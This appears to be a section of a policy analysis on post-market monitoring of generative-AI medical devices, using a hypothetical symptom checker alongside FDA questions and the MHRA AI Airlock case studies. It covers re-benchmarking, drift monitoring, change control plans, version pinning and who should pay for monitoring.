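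Re-benchmarking means rerunning the tests the company used before the product went on sale. The company already knows which test cases are emergencies, so it doesn't have to identify them. If the update made the app miss more of them, the company could find out the same day for little more than the cost of running the model. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. A nightly test would work well for that purpose, although one with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about seven false alarms a year.

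Re-benchmarking is weak because the tests stay the same while the users change. If an advertising campaign brings in thousands of people over 80, or a new infection causes unfamiliar symptoms, the app can keep its perfect score and still fail more patients. A company that repeatedly adjusts its prompts until the app passes will also end up with an app that works better on the test cases than for real people.

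Drift monitoring covers some of this by tracking what people type and what the app tells them. Its most natural measure for version B, the share of users sent to hospital, would not reveal the update in the example, which made the app worse only with heart attacks. If the app also sends 10% of non-emergencies to hospital, it tells users to go there 11,700 times a month before the update and 11,640 times after it. That drop of 60 is smaller than the ordinary variation from month to month. An update that made the app less cautious with everyone would be obvious, because the number would fall by thousands.

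Drift measures can also change for harmless reasons. Octopath, an AI product in the AI Airlock that examines tissue samples for cancer, detected about 91% of what it should have, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week. Its maker attributed the variation to changes in the population. For a symptom checker, every flu season would look like drift. The MHRA's report therefore recommends thresholds based on clinical importance as well as statistics, because statistical tests flag trivial changes in large datasets and can miss dangerous ones in small datasets.

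A supervising model could read every conversation as it happens. If it flagged 90% of the missed emergencies and 1% of all other conversations, a nurse would have about 1,140 conversations to check each month, or 38 a day, and could contact people before they came to harm. This is the only one of the methods that could help the person whose case reveals the error. The FDA asks whether such supervisory agents could support monitoring and how it should evaluate them. Automated scoring by a language model was tested in the Airlock with Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises hospital discharge notes. The MHRA concludes that such scoring is not sufficient as the only safeguard.

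### Planned changes

The maker of a device cleared in the United States needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan can replace some of these submissions. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the effects could be. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device.

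Safe Summarisation's draft plan shows what this might look like for a language model. It covers changes to prompts, reference data, the foundation model and the monitoring itself, with triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off for each. The plan uses the same measures as everyday monitoring, such as the hallucination rate and the completeness of summaries, and a change cannot go ahead if the tool fails any of them. The MHRA found this link between monitoring and change control useful across its case studies.

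For version B, the plan could let the company move to a newer model from the same supplier if the new version passes the original emergency tests. The company could then run both versions on live conversations, show users only the old version's advice, and have doctors read the cases where the two disagree about whether to send the user to hospital. Suppose the new version misses 80 emergencies that the old one catches, catches 20 that the old one misses, and disagrees with it on 2% of non-emergencies. Doctors would read about 2,060 conversations, and the difference between 80 and 20 would be clear.

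This comparison can't detect the 80 emergencies that both versions miss. It also tests only single replies, because the user answers the old version's questions and never sees the new one's. A trial release to 5% of users would test whole conversations, but it would include only about 100 emergencies a month. The old version would be expected to miss five of them and the new one eight, a difference too small to show whether the update is bad. A trial release would still limit the harm from a bad update.

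It is also hard to define in advance which changes count as minor. Hall Render notes a tension between plans that specify changes beforehand and systems that may evolve in ways nobody can fully specify. In the Airlock's case studies, the same technical change to a foundation model could be major or minor depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned in the same way. A non-technical change can matter more, such as a clinic no longer requiring a doctor to confirm the output.

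The FDA has not decided how much oversight it wants over changes to a product. Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before each change. In Great Britain, a draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 contains formal provisions for change plans, but only for products that an approved body assesses. A class I maker wouldn't need such a plan to avoid a reassessment, because no approved body assessed its product.

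In the EU, the maker must tell its notified body about substantial changes. Under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker decided on in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### Changes the maker did not choose

Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning, a supplier's commitment to keep serving one fixed version of its model. Pinning would have prevented the bad update in the example, or at least let the company test the new version first.

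Pinning the model only postpones the problem, however, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. A company with six months' notice can run the comparison described above, but one with two weeks' notice must either use an untested model or switch off its product. Pinning may also let the supplier change other things, such as a safety filter that blocks messages about overdoses before they reach the model. The company should therefore keep running its benchmark even when the supplier says nothing has changed.

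According to Covington, the FDA asks which contractual arrangements and technical controls would let makers detect and respond to such updates. Hall Render's list of contract terms also includes audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. For version B, the contingency plan might be a simple question tree, worse but predictable, that takes over if the model becomes unavailable or fails its nightly test.

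The FDA has suggested a foundation model device master file, through which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions with the supplier's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health care tests for different groups of people, and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

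The master file would let reviewers read about a popular model once instead of piecing the information together from 30 submissions. It would help the symptom checker's maker less, because the maker may never see the file's contents. A commitment in the file to announce updates is also of little use to the maker unless its own contract with the model's developer includes the same commitment.

Suppliers may not file, since filing would be voluntary. Innolitics quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", but thinks a file could help a supplier attract medical customers. That might persuade a company that wants to specialise in health care, but is less likely to persuade one that earns very little of its revenue from device makers and worries about what rivals or litigants could learn from the file.

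### What the AI Airlock found about products in use

The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and examined seven products selected from 51 applications. The makers explored the regulatory problems of their own products, so the results are useful case studies rather than independent trials.

The clearest measurements come from TORTUS, an AI scribe for health professionals. Its maker tested safety controls in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run on real consultations. One control removed invented content and worked in both settings. The other, Context Guardrail, was meant to stop people from manipulating the model into exceeding its purpose. It worked in the virtual tests but had no significant effect on real consultations, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the model. A company that tests version B mainly against hostile users could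 make the same mistake and overlook ordinary users whose innocent questions lead the model beyond its purpose.

TORTUS's maker detected possible out-of-scope output in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them. The MHRA doesn't explain which control produced this improvement, which is puzzling given the result for Context Guardrail. Possible out-of-scope output can also vary in seriousness, since adding a likely diagnosis to a note is a bigger problem than tidying up a vague sentence. Still, one note in five is far too many when a product's legal status depends on staying within its stated purpose, as version A's does.

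Scope problems are much easier to monitor than missed emergencies because they are common. If 39% of conversations go out of scope, reviewing 500 at random is enough to estimate the rate to within about four percentage points. A maker of version A could therefore hardly claim it had no practical way of knowing how often this happened.

A product can also move beyond its intended purpose through small additions. Participants thought that blood results, a long-term memory and personalised advice together made Numan's health coach look like a medical device, though each feature was low-risk alone. Version A could change in the same way if it began to remember earlier conversations. An article about chest tightness is general information, but a reminder that the user also mentioned it on Monday and Wednesday looks a lot like monitoring a patient. The MHRA recommends periodic reviews that consider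 all the features together.

The Airlock's other main finding is that human oversight can weaken over time. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, which on the usual definition means about one wrong item in 91. A tool this reliable could well produce the reliance bias that delegates described. The concern is well founded, but the Airlock did not measure any decline in checking.

A decline would matter a great deal for the nurse variant of version B. In the earlier example, the software was wrong for 1% of callers and the nurse caught nine in ten of those errors. If she catches only half of them a year later, bad advice reaches five callers in 1,000 instead of one. Monitoring only the software would miss this change, because the software would be as accurate as before.

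The MHRA's report mentions review time and how much people edit as possible signs of how carefully they check. For a nurse line, the equivalents would be how long the nurse looks at the advice and how often she overrules it. Both are ambiguous, because short reviews may reflect experience and few overrulings may reflect a better model. A more direct test would be to slip in occasional practice calls with wrong advice and count how many she catches. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of fake weapons. Nurses might resent the test, and the service would have to make sure that no real caller got the wrong advice.

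The maker of DeepX AI, which helps to triage possible skin cancers, explored whether a change control plan could deliberately reduce oversight, with clinicians confirming fewer of the product's outputs at each planned stage. The maker would at least have to gather evidence before each stage, which isn't required when oversight fades because people are busy.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

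The FDA is considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. It might, for example, authorise version B after 300 test emergencies instead of 1,000, on condition that the company reviews real emergencies every month.

Innolitics argues strongly for shifting the balance of evidence, now roughly 90% before sale and 10% after, towards evidence gathered after sale. It says that a study before sale tests one frozen version on one population, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted, and that a serious manufacturer will do it anyway. Innolitics sells the kind of monitoring systems it recommends, but its point about frozen versions is a good one, because suppliers have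 already replaced some of the models that were studied.

The main objection is that users bear the uncertainty until monitoring finds the problem. If the app in the example went on sale missing 8% of emergencies instead of the promised 5%, a monthly review of 1,000 emergencies would probably reveal the problem after about 60 additional misses. Detecting it through incident reports would take about a year and 720 additional misses. The trade is reasonable only if the company can actually find and review emergencies, and it should have to prove that it can before selling the app, not just promise to monitor.

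Regulators also have less leverage once a product is on sale. Until authorisation, the company can't earn anything without providing the evidence. Afterwards, the FDA has to pursue a company whose customers like the product. The agency has had this problem with drugs that it approved early on the condition that companies ran further trials. Some companies took years to finish those trials, and in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a trial be under way before it grants such an approval. Lenz suspects that the FDA may need new powers for devices too. She notes that the agency has long had guidance allowing later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to use that guidance.

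In Britain, the National Commission wants continuous oversight, with staged authorisation that would limit how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak. The approach raised in the FDA's question, as it stands, would let a less certain product go straight to everyone. The MHRA's Airlock report calls for monitoring to complement strong evidence from before sale, and doesn't suggest that it could replace that evidence.

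### Who should do the monitoring, and who should pay

The argument about responsibility predates the 2026 discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, an American association of device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The FDA then asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use and received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

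RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the groups' argument that the quality-system regulation already gives the FDA the controls it needs. This is largely true for a device that changes only when its maker changes it, and a universal monitoring duty would be wasteful for, say, software that measures bones on an X-ray. The argument is less convincing for version B, because quality-system action usually starts with complaints, and missed emergencies generate hardly any.

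The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is more moderate and wants monitoring requirements to increase with a product's risk. The *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to the FDA's earlier request on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association also asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices, and to address the infrastructure and resource barriers to monitoring.

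For the patient version of the app, only the maker could realistically review the conversations. Reading about 6,000 a month would take 500 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost $75,000 a month, or 75 cents for each conversation the app handles. A paid app could probably absorb this cost, but a free one would struggle. If a company can't afford to find out how often its app misses heart attacks, that is arguably a reason not to sell it.

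Responsibility is harder to divide for the nurse variant, because calculating a miss rate requires both the advice line's caller records and the company's logs. It would make sense for the advice line to supply outcomes and for the company to pay for the analysis and include the cost in its price. A large health system could supply the outcomes, but a small rural hospital may have nobody who can extract the data. This is presumably the kind of barrier the hospital association has in mind.

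Small makers have a statistical problem as well as a financial one. An app with 5,000 conversations a month has about 100 emergencies, so it would need ten months to collect 1,000 even if it found every one. It would harm fewer people in that time than a popular app, but each user would run the same risk. The foundation model might also change two or three times in that period, and the company would then never have enough data on any single version. Innolitics recommends the trade partly to save young companies the cost of studies before sale, but it would work best for products that already have many users.
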